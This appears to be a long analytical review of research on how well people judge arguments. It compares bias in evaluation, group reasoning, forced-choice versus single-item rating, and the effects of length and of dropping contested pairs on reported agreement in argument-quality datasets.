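### Bias in evaluation

But a reviewer who disagrees with an argument isn't necessarily a good judge of it. In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with almost identical methods, one that seemed to show it deters crime and one that seemed to show the opposite. Participants consistently thought the study whose conclusion they disliked was much more poorly conducted. Researchers later found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, and spend most of the extra time looking for counterarguments. In Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's study of political arguments, the most knowledgeable participants were the most likely to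 finish more convinced of their original view.

Mercier and Sperber report these findings themselves and argue that they fit the theory, which predicts bias when people produce arguments. In their view, participants in such experiments already have an opinion they want to defend, so when asked to evaluate an argument, they mostly produce arguments for or against it.

This defence is psychologically plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every biased evaluation counts as production, evaluation will look unbiased whatever people do. The defence also doesn't help an organisation whose reviewers have opinions, as experts on a conceptual question nearly always do. A utilitarian reviewing an objection to utilitarianism is in much the same position as Lord's participants.

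The two lines of research are easier to reconcile if we separate strictness, which is how readily someone rejects arguments of any kind, from discrimination, which is how much more readily they reject bad arguments than good ones. Lord's participants were stricter with unwelcome studies, but the studies' methods were nearly the same, so there was little real difference in quality to detect. Trouche's participants became stricter and also discriminated better. Disagreement may well make reviewers more alert to real flaws while also lowering their opinion of arguments that have none. If so, a panel whose members disagree with each other would be safer than a panel of sceptics.

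### One correct argument in a group

Experiments on groups provide the most striking evidence that people recognise good arguments they didn't think of. Many use the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing 4, E, 7 and K, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. The right cards are E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

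Only about 10% to 20% of people solve this problem alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% succeeded. Later studies found smaller but still large differences. In one, correct responses rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups, and in another from 20% to 63%. Researchers call this "truth wins", because a single member who understands the problem usually convinces the others.

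If a member with the right answer always convinces the others, a group succeeds whenever at least one member can solve the problem. With a solo success rate of 10%, a group of five contains a solver 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, and with 20%, 67% of the time. The best groups seem to do better than that. Mercier and Sperber say that in many cases nobody had the right answer at first, and the group put it together from partly correct ideas. So a group's success isn't due only to good judging, because its members also invent arguments during the discussion.

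Another possibility is that groups follow whoever sounds most confident. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reviews evidence that this happens. In one study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

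An experiment designed to rule out the influence of confidence gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles. One was to find the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first. After answering and explaining their reasoning, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant and could change their answer. The arguments were of similar length and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". When students with a wrong answer read a correct argument, they switched to the right answer in 45% of cases. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one.

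The difference between the arguments may not fully explain this asymmetry, because the readers differed too. The students who resisted bad arguments had already solved the puzzle, so they may have resisted because they had the skill that writing an argument requires. Among students who couldn't solve it, a correct and very short argument still failed to convince more than half the time.

In a second experiment, 215 people online received a different puzzle and an argument against their answer. The least confident participants were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. In two more experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, the group member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants could then solve similar problems alone. Mercier later described an experiment that raised or lowered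 people's confidence in their wrong answers by asking them to think carefully or answer quickly. He reported that prior confidence didn't affect how they evaluated a conclusive argument.

People seem to need to hear the argument for a counterintuitive answer, not just see the answer, before they accept it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared large groups that could discuss a reasoning problem with groups whose members could only show each other their answers. The correct but counterintuitive answer spread in the groups that could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all in the others. This makes it less likely that Trouche's deceived participants were just recognising a correct answer on the screen, although the two setups are quite different.

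If everyone in a group discussion agrees at the start, members supply each other with more reasons for the same view, and the group becomes more extreme. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when members disagree but share an incentive to get things right. Mercier's explanation, in a 2016 review, is that the more opinions conflict, the more time people spend evaluating arguments compared with producing them.

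The philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran argue in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin* that these results are a difficulty for the theory. If reasoning exists to persuade, discussion should make people quicker to defend what they already believe, yet people in these groups change their minds. Mercier and Sperber can answer that reasoning serves listeners as well as speakers, and that listeners benefit from accepting sound arguments. The experimental results don't depend on which side is right about why reasoning evolved.

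These results depend on the kind of problem. Groups settle on the right answer in what researchers call intellective tasks, where someone who has the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Nobody can demonstrate in that sense that utilitarianism is false. The Aunt Dahlia argument is closer to these tasks than most philosophy is, because a reader who sees the point about the second premise is likely to find it decisive. The critique of ethnic quotas, which split the expert raters, is probably more typical of philosophy.

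### Do people need training to evaluate arguments?

In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's paper, the philosopher Maralee Harrell challenges the claim that ordinary people evaluate arguments well. Evaluating an argument requires judging both its content, meaning whether the premises are true, and its structure, meaning whether the premises would support the conclusion if they were true. She argues that people without specific training generally do this badly. In her own studies, untrained college students could find an argument's conclusion, but without prompting they were poor at identifying the premises and explaining how they supported it. She also cites experiments in which people's view of who bore the burden of proof depended on who spoke first, and others in which people mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. She doubts that low motivation explains the poor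 results, because students improved after courses in argument analysis, where they had grades at stake.

Mercier and Sperber reply that most of these studies test whether people can describe arguments, which is a different skill from using them. A skilled arguer may be unable to diagram an argument, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to say what a verb is. Mercier and Sperber also reinterpret some of the findings. In the burden-of-proof experiment, for example, the first speaker opened with a contentious claim about abortion, so it was reasonable to expect that speaker to defend it.

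The reply works better for everyday argument than for professional review, because reviewers often have to explain where an argument fails, which requires the skills Harrell tests. But her commentary doesn't show that judging is as hard as writing. Even if untrained people do both badly, as she thinks, they could still be better at one than the other.

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, tested how well people recognise common fallacies. Their 58 Finnish volunteers read 120 short arguments one at a time and clicked "strong" or "weak". One fallacious argument was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people, because petting cats relieves stress. One reasonable argument was that people shouldn't drive drunk, because alcohol slows reactions and driving requires quick ones. After 60 arguments, the researchers told 30 of the volunteers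 to go by first impressions and the other 28 to think carefully.

Error rates were very low throughout. The volunteers who went by first impressions became about a third faster, but neither group's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. People typically took about 12 seconds over the arguments they got wrong, compared with 8 over those they got right. When they got one wrong, their mouse cursor tended to drift towards the correct button before they clicked the wrong one. The researchers think this shows that people have sound intuitions about fallacies, even when they end up ignoring them. About 65% of the volunteers said they didn't know terms such as "straw man" or "slippery slope". The researchers found no systematic differences between people with more and less knowledge of this kind, which counts against the strongest version of Harrell's view.

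But the task was easy, and participants made so few errors that careful thought had little room to help. The sample was also small and, in the researchers' view, high-achieving. Three experts had screened the arguments, and the main analysis dropped any that one of them found hard to assess or on which they took opposite sides. This removed 10 of the 63 fallacies and 28 of the 57 arguments written to be reasonable, though including them didn't change the overall pattern. The experts apparently found it much easier to agree that an argument was bad than that one was good. If this holds more widely, reviewers will be more reliable at rejecting clearly bad arguments than at confirming that an argument is good.

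Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also describe earlier studies suggesting that people asked to evaluate an argument often consider whether its claims are believable but neglect the hardest part, which is judging whether the reasons support the conclusion. People did better when researchers asked them to rate believability and strength separately. Review forms could easily include these two ratings.

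### The missing comparison

None of these experiments had the same people write arguments and then choose between two written by others. Trouche's participants wrote and evaluated arguments, but they saw one at a time and decided whether to accept it. The group members wrote, listened and revised all at once, and the Finnish volunteers wrote nothing. The nearest case may be a 1999 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who had people solve reasoning problems and then read one argument for the standard answer and one against it. On most problems, more people moved to the standard answer than away from it. But the researchers wrote both arguments, and as Trouche, Sander and Mercier point out, experts may find it hard to write an equally good argument for an answer they believe is wrong.

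Trouche's numbers can be used to estimate roughly what a direct comparison would find. Signal detection theory is a standard method for separating how well people tell good arguments from bad ones from how strict they are overall. Under its usual assumptions, people who reject 66% of bad arguments and 41% of good ones would pick the good one from a mixed pair about 67% of the time. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 68%. Both figures fall between the 62% and 74% that Marcoci and colleagues' novices and experts achieved when they actually chose between two justifications.

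The same people had produced valid answers 41% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, with five options to choose from. After correcting both tasks for chance, the scores are 0.26 for producing and 0.34 for choosing in the first experiment, and 0.29 and 0.36 in the second. Choosing is only slightly ahead, and the calculation is fragile. It assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, but these problems are designed to attract a particular wrong answer. It also relies on the participants who failed to notice the trick, who had done worse than the others at producing answers.

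## Choosing the better-reasoned argument when the right answer is known

Trouche's participants accepted or rejected one argument at a time. Marcoci and colleagues had people choose between two arguments on problems with known answers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded their work as part of a programme to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports.

### How the study worked

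The researchers formed 18 teams of 5 to 21 people from 233 volunteers and gave them 48 hours to solve 19 problems. Two problems were repeats, which left 17. The problems included visual puzzles and exam questions in logic and reading comprehension. Teams also had to locate a photograph, estimate the number of sweets in a jar and predict a move in a game of checkers. Each team submitted one answer per problem with a written rationale. In half the teams, members had to work alone for the first day before sharing answers. The teams produced 279 rationales, averaging 162 words.

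Next, 218 workers on Mechanical Turk read a problem and two of the rationales for it, then chose the one they thought justified its answer better. They had no training, couldn't declare a tie and didn't know which answer was more accurate. Three workers judged each pair. The researchers report 1,915 "comparisons and choices", which must be the number of pairs, because each worker saw 26.4 pairs on average and together they made about 5,750 choices, or three per pair.

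Six experts then judged nine of the problems. All had taught and graded logic, and each had or was completing a postgraduate degree in logic or the psychology of reasoning. Two experts judged each of the 1,162 possible pairs.

When one side's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices chose that side 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, but the experts had a different mix of problems. On the nine problems that both groups judged, novices chose the more accurate side 66% of the time and experts 76%, so 10 points is a fairer estimate of the experts' lead.

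Novices took a median of about 9 seconds to choose, and experts about 14, because most pairs contained rationales that the rater had already seen. Mean times were higher, at 30 seconds for novices and 27 for experts, because first readings were slow.

### Large differences between problems

| Problem | Teams' answers correct | Novices chose the more accurate side | Experts chose the more accurate side |
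|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning 1 | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Identifying a document | 17% | 74% | – |
| Locating a photograph 3 | 57% | 74% | – |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Reading comprehension 1 | 75% | 69% | 87% |
| Locating a photograph 2 | 43% | 68% | – |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
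| Locating a photograph 1 | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Probability 2 | 51% | 55% | – |
| Probability 1 | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Predicting a checkers move | 67% | 52% | – |
| Reading comprehension 2 | 79% | 52% | – |
| Sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% | – |
| Critical reasoning 2 | 86% | 36% | – |

Novices were within two points of chance on four problems and well below it on one. But the most extreme scores depend on very few wrong rationales. On the visual puzzle, 15 of the 16 rationales had the right answer, so the novices' 98% shows only that they could spot the one that didn't. On the second critical reasoning problem, only about two of the 13 rationales were wrong. If those two were well written, that alone could explain the novices' 36%.

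The experts failed on the first probability problem. There are two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in Group B, 60% do. Someone drawn at random from the 200 says they have no licence. How likely is it that they belong to Group A? Since 80 people in Group A and 40 in Group B have no licence, the answer is 80/120, or about 67%.

Marcoci and colleagues reproduce two of the teams' rationales. In the first, the team counts the people without licences, as above, and gets 67%. In the second, the team sets out Bayes' theorem in symbols but uses the shares of people who do have a licence, and gets 25%. A hurried reader could easily mistake the second for the more rigorous one.

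But most choices on this problem seem to have been between two wrong answers. Only about one of the 15 rationales had the right answer, so at most 14 of the 105 possible pairs included it, and judging by the reported margin of error, most of the 105 pairs counted. The experts' 44% therefore reflects how they ranked mistaken arguments more than whether they could recognise a sound one.

On other problems, accuracy may be a poor measure of reasoning. A team could reason sensibly about the jar of sweets and still get the wrong answer. The correct answer to the checkers problem was the move a player made next in a real game, and players don't always make the best-justified move. Even a perfect judge of reasoning might do little better than chance on such problems.

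### Agreeing more often than being right

Two novices agreed with each other on 70.58% of choices and two experts on 80.98%, so both groups agreed more often than they were right.

Suppose two raters each have probability p of choosing the more accurate side of a given pair, and they choose independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

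When p is between 0.5 and 1, this is never greater than p. For example, at p = 0.74 it is about 0.62. So if raters were at least as likely as not to be right on every pair, they would agree at most as often as they were right. The experts agreed 81% of the time but were right only 74% of the time, so on some pairs they must have tended to prefer the less accurate side. The same is true of the novices.

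The agreement figures also cover pairs with equally accurate answers. Unless raters agreed unusually often on those pairs, they shared a standard that sometimes led them to choose the argument with the less accurate answer. That standard may have been a good one, since a team can reach the right answer by a bad argument, or it may have been a shared bias, such as a preference for longer texts.

### How much could length explain?

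For the nine problems that both groups judged, Marcoci and colleagues calculated how often each rationale won its comparisons. Win rates from novices' judgments correlated 0.34 with accuracy, and those from experts' judgments correlated 0.41. The rationale's word count, which can be measured without reading it, correlated 0.27.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict win rates from 121 features of the text. Its predictions correlated above 0.5 with the win rates of rationales not used in training. The version for novices used only two features. One measured comparisons and references to past cases, based on words like "average", "last" and "than", and the other measured elaboration, based on words like "moreover". Word count was not one of the two, but it correlated 0.72 with the first. The model predicted accuracy better than word count did on familiar problems, but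 struggled to match it on new ones.

So raters' choices partly follow surface features, and those features give some information about accuracy. The researchers didn't test how well raters would do if both rationales were the same length.

Their second check on validity has the same weakness. They expected larger teams to reason better, and raters preferred the larger teams' work. Novices chose a 21-person team's work over a 5-person team's 82% of the time, and experts 85%. But larger teams also wrote more, with a correlation of 0.33 between team size and word count. The preference was much weaker for teams closer in size, with experts choosing the work of 15-person teams over that of 10-person teams only 52% of the time.

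### Why the conference version has higher figures

*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper about the same two experiments, reported 68% accuracy for novices and 78% for experts. It counted how often the majority of a pair's raters chose the more accurate side, while the 2023 article counts individual choices. Majorities are usually more accurate than individuals. If three novices each had a 62.2% chance of being right and made independent errors, their majority would be right 68% of the time, which matches the conference figure.

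That match is partly coincidence, because the two versions also use different averages. The conference figures are plain averages of the percentages for each problem. A plain average of the 2023 percentages gives 65% for novices and 81% for experts. So only about half of the novices' drop from 68% to 62% can come from counting individual choices, and the experts' plain average rose.

The rest of the difference seems to come from pooling, because the 2023 totals appear to weight every choice equally, which makes problems with more usable pairs count for more. The visual puzzle, where experts were 93% accurate, has only 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while the first probability problem, where they were 44% accurate, has up to 105 usable pairs. The two versions also describe different rules for deciding which answer was more accurate. The first version used closeness to the correct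 solution, and the second used how many of a problem's questions each team got right.

None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. The 2023 figures are the better guide for an organisation that will have one reviewer judge each pair, and the conference figures are closer to what a panel of three would achieve.

### What teams could write and what raters could recognise

The document identification task best supports the claim that judging is easier than writing. Only 17% of the teams' answers were correct, but novices chose the correct side 74% of the time. The conference paper uses a photograph of São Paulo to explain how this can happen. Finding the location takes someone who knows the city's phone booths and streetlights, but that person can then convince everyone else with a link to a street-level view. The reverse happened on the second critical reasoning problem,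 where 86% of the teams' answers were correct but novices usually chose the wrong side.

On the nine shared problems, experts' accuracy correlated strongly with the teams' success (about 0.93, or 0.82 without the first probability problem). For novices the correlation was about 0.77 on those nine problems but 0.29 across all 17. Nine problems are too few for precise estimates, but the experts tended to be best at recognising good arguments where people could already write them. A developer who needs help with the hardest questions would want reviewers to be best where people struggle to write good arguments.

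These comparisons don't cleanly test judging against writing. The teams had far more time than the judges, and nobody asked the judges to solve the problems, so we don't know whether a novice who recognised the right document could have found the right answer alone. The judges were also doing a different task, since they had to pick the better justification whether or not its answer was right.

The earlier formula for a judge who picks between two drafts gives the combined effect. A novice choosing between two randomly drawn answers to the document problem would raise the chance of a correct one from 17% to about 24%. On the logical reasoning problem, an expert would raise it from 61% to about 71%. On the second critical reasoning problem, a novice would lower it from 86% to about 83%.

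### Saving comparisons with a tree

To reduce the number of comparisons that forced choice requires, Marcoci and colleagues tried an AVL tree, a data structure from computer science. The tree keeps the rationales in order, and earlier choices determine which two are compared next. This relies on transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A small example shows how it works:

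1. The tree starts with rationale A. The rater prefers B to A, so B goes on A's better side.
2. The rater prefers C to A and then C to B. The tree is now a lopsided chain, so the program rearranges it, with B at the top, A on its worse side and C on its better side. This needs no new judgement.
3. D arrives, and the rater compares it with B. If D is better, the rater compares it with C and can skip A, since anything better than B should also beat A. If D is worse than B, the rater compares it with A and skips C.

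Placing D takes two comparisons instead of three. Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining positions, so the savings grow quickly. With seven rationales already in a balanced tree, placing an eighth takes three comparisons instead of seven.

One mistake can permanently affect the ranking. If the rater wrongly prefers D to B, D goes on the better side, and no later comparison can move it below B. When raters compare every pair instead, the other results can outweigh a single mistake.

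The researchers tested the method on their existing data by checking how well its rankings matched the ranking from all raters and all comparisons:

| Method | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, one rater | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Tree, all raters (three novices or two experts) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Tree, one rater | 0.58 | 0.47 |

With one rater, the tree distorts the ranking badly. With three novices per comparison, it does about as well as one novice judging every pair. Counting all three novices, the tree takes about 3 × n × log₂(n) judgements for n rationales. That is about 1,993 instead of 4,950 for 100 rationales, and about 29,897 instead of 499,500 for 1,000. But the correlations only measure how well the tree reproduces the same raters' full ranking, which may itself be a poor guide to accuracy.

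It is less clear how transitive the choices were. Marcoci and colleagues report that transitivity held for 90.35% of sets of three rationales with experts and 73.9% with novices. Three pairwise choices among three rationales have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so random choices would be transitive 75% of the time. If the researchers counted each set once, the novices did no better than chance. But novices agreed with each other far more often than they would have by choosing at random, so a different way of counting may explain the figure. The researchers don't describe how they counted.

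### Later evidence and remaining doubts

The experiments by Marcoci and colleagues don't support their conclusion that forced choice eliminates the variability between and within raters that affects rating scales. Two novices disagreed on 29% of choices, and the researchers report no test of whether raters would make the same choices again. Nobody scored the rationales individually, so the study can't show that comparing them was more reliable than scoring them.

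The ban on ties may have made the raters look worse than they were. The researchers suspect that allowing ties would have increased agreement, because raters had to guess when two rationales seemed equally good. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared AI answers and could declare a tie, which they did in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they agreed with a language model's ranking of the answers' correctness 41 times, or 72%. Tossing a coin for the ties would have lowered agreement to about 63%.

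In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms at once and decided which was valid. The first two experiments found no evidence that people favoured believable conclusions. This is encouraging for forced choice, though a syllogism is much simpler than most written arguments. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people trained in logical reasoning were better at telling two argumentative texts apart, while people without that training paid more attention to meaning and personal feelings. This fits Marcoci's study, in which experts also did better. *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* (2025) reports that the case for having non-experts judge second-language essays still depends largely on concurrent validity, which is how well their judgements match another measure of the same work.

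There seems to be no direct replication of Marcoci's study. The closest later test, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), included the scoring that Marcoci's study lacked. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work for 30 tasks, with prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate quality. For each task, 51 practising lawyers either compared pairs of documents or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria, though they could skip tasks outside their expertise. Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and their scores matched it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median scoring took 4.7.

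The intended order of quality is a weaker standard than a known answer, because prompting for excellent work doesn't guarantee excellent work. The lawyers' low scoring accuracy may also be due to the criteria, since two documents of different intended quality tied about three quarters of the time when scored on the same criterion.

Yang and colleagues did test the effect of length. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the worse ones to reverse this and had lawyers judge 300 more pairs. If being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. They would then be right about 56% of the time on documents of equal length. Yang and colleagues caution that favoring longer documents may not be a bias, since good legal work often has to be long to cover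 unusual cases.

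## The same items scored singly and compared in pairs

Researchers in computational linguistics have collected hundreds of thousands of human judgements of short arguments, mostly to train programs that recognise good ones. Some of these arguments have both scores and pairwise choices, so we can check whether the two methods give the same answer and which produces more agreement among judges. The results are hard to interpret because researchers usually picked the pairs carefully and often discarded some afterwards.

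### Picking the longer argument

In 2016 Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published a collection of 1,052 arguments from debate websites. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two arguments on the same side of an issue, chose the more convincing one and explained why in their own words. Five workers judged each of more than 16,000 pairs.

In *Are You Convinced?* (2019), Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues predicted these choices correctly 77% of the time by always picking the longer argument. Habernal and Gurevych's two programs had scored 76% and 78%, and the best program in the comparison scored 81%.

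Workers most often said they preferred an argument because it had more details, facts or examples, which take words to provide, so choosing the longer argument wasn't necessarily lazy. The collection also mixes bare claims with pieces of evidence, which are usually longer. But a researcher can't tell from such pairs how well people judge reasoning when length gives no clue.

Gleize and colleagues built a new collection from 1,884 sentences of evidence in Wikipedia. The two sentences in each pair were on the same topic, and neither was more than 30% longer than the other. Always picking the longer sentence predicted people's choices about as well as always picking the first. Average chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.33 among online workers and 0.38 among the team's in-house experts. If people chose each side equally often, these figures correspond to raw agreement of about 67%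 and 69%.

Habernal and Gurevych gave no chance-corrected figure to show how far agreement fell once length stopped helping. They reported that the best-ranked worker for each pair matched the final label 93.5% of the time, which is little evidence of how often a typical worker did.

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, found a similar pattern in a later collection of pairwise choices. The quality scores they derived from the choices correlated about 0.64 with length, but only 0.28 to 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words, depending on the aspect of quality. They conclude that much of the effect comes from very short texts that deserve their low scores. That is plausible, although correlations also tend to shrink when the range of lengths is narrower.

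Scoring arguments one at a time doesn't remove the correlation with length. Gienapp and colleagues mention a 2015 study that also found it when workers rated single arguments with a slider.

### Two questions about the same arguments

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected both kinds of judgement in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*. They gathered 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words for or against positions such as banning gambling. For each argument, 15 to 17 online workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion of the topic. An argument's score is the share of workers who said yes. Workers also compared 14,000 pairs of arguments on the same side, choosing the one they thought most people would prefer.

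| | Single arguments | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance-corrected agreement between workers | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between two panels' results | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The advantage for pairs looks enormous, but the two tasks differed in much more than format.

The researchers chose pairs that were likely to have a clear winner. Both arguments had to take a clear side, their lengths could differ by no more than 20%, and their scores had to differ by at least 0.2. The collection contains about 1.26 million possible pairs of arguments for the same position, so the 14,000 pairs are a small and favourable selection. The single-argument task had no such filter, so workers judged every argument, including the middling ones.

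Toledo and colleagues also screened the workers differently. In the pairwise task, they removed workers who agreed too little with the others about quality or failed too many hidden test questions about it. They took the correct answers from earlier scores at first, and later from pairs on which at least 90% of workers had agreed. Workers got an alert whenever they failed a test question, so they learned the majority's standard. In the single-argument task, the test questions asked only whether an argument was for or against the topic.

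The wording may also have mattered, because people who disagree about whether an argument is good may still agree about which of two arguments would be more popular.

The second row of the table has a simpler problem. For single arguments, the researchers split each panel and compared halves of at least seven workers. For pairs, they compared two full panels of about sixteen. Larger panels give steadier results, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If two panels' results correlate at r, panels k times as large should correlate at

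kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Increasing the panel from seven workers to sixteen raises the figure from 0.53 to about 0.72, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap to 0.81. The rest may come from filtering, because the researchers repeated only pairs on which at least 70% of the first panel had agreed.

The scores can still be useful with a kappa of 0.10. The same formula implies that one worker's answers would correlate only about 0.14 with another's, but that the average of sixteen workers' answers is fairly stable. An organisation can therefore tolerate low agreement between individuals if it has many cheap reviewers, but not if it has only two experts.

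### How often scores and choices match

In Toledo's data, the argument with the higher score won the direct comparison 75% of the time. When the scores differed by more than 0.5, it won 84.3% of the time.

In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) studied this in more detail with 30,497 new arguments. Ten workers answered the same yes-or-no question about each one. The workers came from a group of 600 who had been reliable in earlier tasks, yet their chance-corrected agreement on quality was only 0.12. The researchers scored each argument by giving more weight to workers who tended to agree with others.

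They then sorted pairs into bands by the gap in score, took 150 pairs from each band, and asked seven workers to choose the better argument in each pair. They dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% of workers agreed.

| Gap in score | Pairs dropped | Choices that matched the scores in the remaining pairs | Matches if a coin decided the dropped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 15% | 66% | 63.6% |
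| 0.25 to 0.50 | 13% | 74% | 70.9% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6% | 90% | 87.6% |
| Over 0.75 | 3% | 100% | 98.5% |

The perfect result in the last row applies to fewer than 1% of all pairs, so an organisation would rarely benefit from it. When scores are close, which is the usual reason for wanting a direct comparison, the two methods disagree about a third of the time.

Gretz and colleagues treat the direct choices as the standard and test how well the scores reproduce them. But both the choices and the scores come from small panels, and there is nothing in the data to show which is right when they conflict. Even if both methods measured the same quality with the same accuracy, they would often disagree by chance about arguments of nearly equal merit.

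### Dropping the close calls

In another test, Gretz and colleagues used 850 pairs on which two scoring formulas disagreed about the better argument. They dropped 27% of the pairs because agreement was below 70%. These pairs were unusually hard, so the rate for ordinary pairs is probably lower. In the samples sorted by gap in score, they dropped between 3% and 23%, depending on the formula and the size of the gap.

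Dropping these pairs makes people look more reliable than they are. Suppose seven workers each toss a coin to judge every pair. They split 4 to 3 about 55% of the time, and the 70% rule removes those pairs. In the remaining pairs, two workers agree about 59% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.17.

With a larger panel, fewer pairs pass by chance. If sixteen workers tossed coins, only about 8% of pairs would pass. Toledo and colleagues had panels of about this size and used the same 70% rule to select pairs for training computer programs, which cut the set from 14,000 pairs to 9,100. So the workers didn't produce a clear majority on about a third of the pairs, even though the researchers had chosen pairs that seemed likely to have a clear winner. The kappa of 0.42 was calculated before this cut, so the 70% rule did not inflate it, though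 the choice of pairs and workers may have.

Gleize and colleagues removed pairs on which the majority was smaller than 60%. In a pilot with 105 pairs, they compared the majority choices of online workers with those of their in-house experts. After they removed 21 indecisive pairs, the two groups agreed on 84% of the rest. If the groups had agreed on half of the 21 removed pairs, as expected by chance, overall agreement would have been about 77%.

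Selection probably also helps explain why these collections contain so few circular preferences. Toledo and colleagues found that transitivity held in 96.2% of triples of arguments. In all the triples, any two arguments differed in score by at least 0.2, so the best and worst differed by at least 0.4. Cycles are unlikely among arguments that far apart in score.

Removing contested pairs is reasonable when the goal is to give a program clean examples to learn from. But an organisation that reviews difficult arguments needs to keep them, because it is on those pairs that it most needs to know how reliable its reviewers are.

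### Ratings on detailed scales

Three experts also rated 320 of Habernal and Gurevych's arguments as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions, such as whether the premises are believable and whether the points come in a sensible order. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these ratings in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* and had 108 students rate the same arguments with simplified definitions.

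| Krippendorff's alpha | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on any dimension | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Lowest on any dimension | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| All dimensions together | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Students agreed most about whether an argument's premises were believable, and experts agreed most about whether the argument was reasonable. Asking narrower questions didn't reliably increase agreement, since both groups agreed almost as much about overall quality.

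Selection also inflates these numbers. The original researchers picked the three experts from a pool of seven partly because those three had agreed with each other in a pilot. For 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most.

The 71% agreement among Marcoci's novices on forced choices has to be corrected for chance before it is compared with an alpha of about 0.4. After correction, it is about 0.41. Gleize's figures for pairs, 0.33 and 0.38, are slightly lower than the 0.37 and 0.40 for ratings. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that rating is at least as reliable as comparing, but that conclusion is no better justified than the opposite one drawn from Toledo's 0.10 and 0.42.

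Agreement on ratings and agreement on pairwise choices aren't comparable even after correcting for chance, because disagreement means something different in each. Suppose one expert rates three critiques 1, 1 and 2, and another rates them 2, 2 and 3. Their agreement on ratings is poor because the second expert scores every critique a point higher, yet both would choose the third critique over either of the others. Agreement on pairs also depends on how far apart the two items are, while agreement on ratings depends on how much the whole set varies. A fair comparison needs the same people to rate the items and compare them in pairs, with the ratings then converted into choices.

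### One worker per pair

Gienapp and colleagues wanted the advantages of comparing arguments without having to judge every pair. They built the collection of 1,271 arguments that Ocampo and colleagues later used. Workers made 41,859 judgements, a total that counts those on logic, style and usefulness in a debate separately.

The sampling plan works like this:

1. Divide the arguments on a topic at random into eight equal groups, and arrange the groups in a ring.
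2. Compare each argument with every other argument in its own group.
3. Compare it with every argument in the two neighbouring groups as well.

With 64 arguments, each group contains eight, so an argument meets 7 opponents in its own group and 16 in the neighbouring ones, or 23 of a possible 63. Every argument appears equally often, and the ring links all the groups, so the Bradley-Terry model can put the arguments on one scale.

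Gienapp's team says that its method saves up to 93% of the effort compared with a design like Habernal and Gurevych's, in which five workers judge every possible pair. Gienapp's workers judged about 34% of the pairs, so the sampling plan alone saved about 66%. The rest of the saving came from asking one worker about each pair instead of five.

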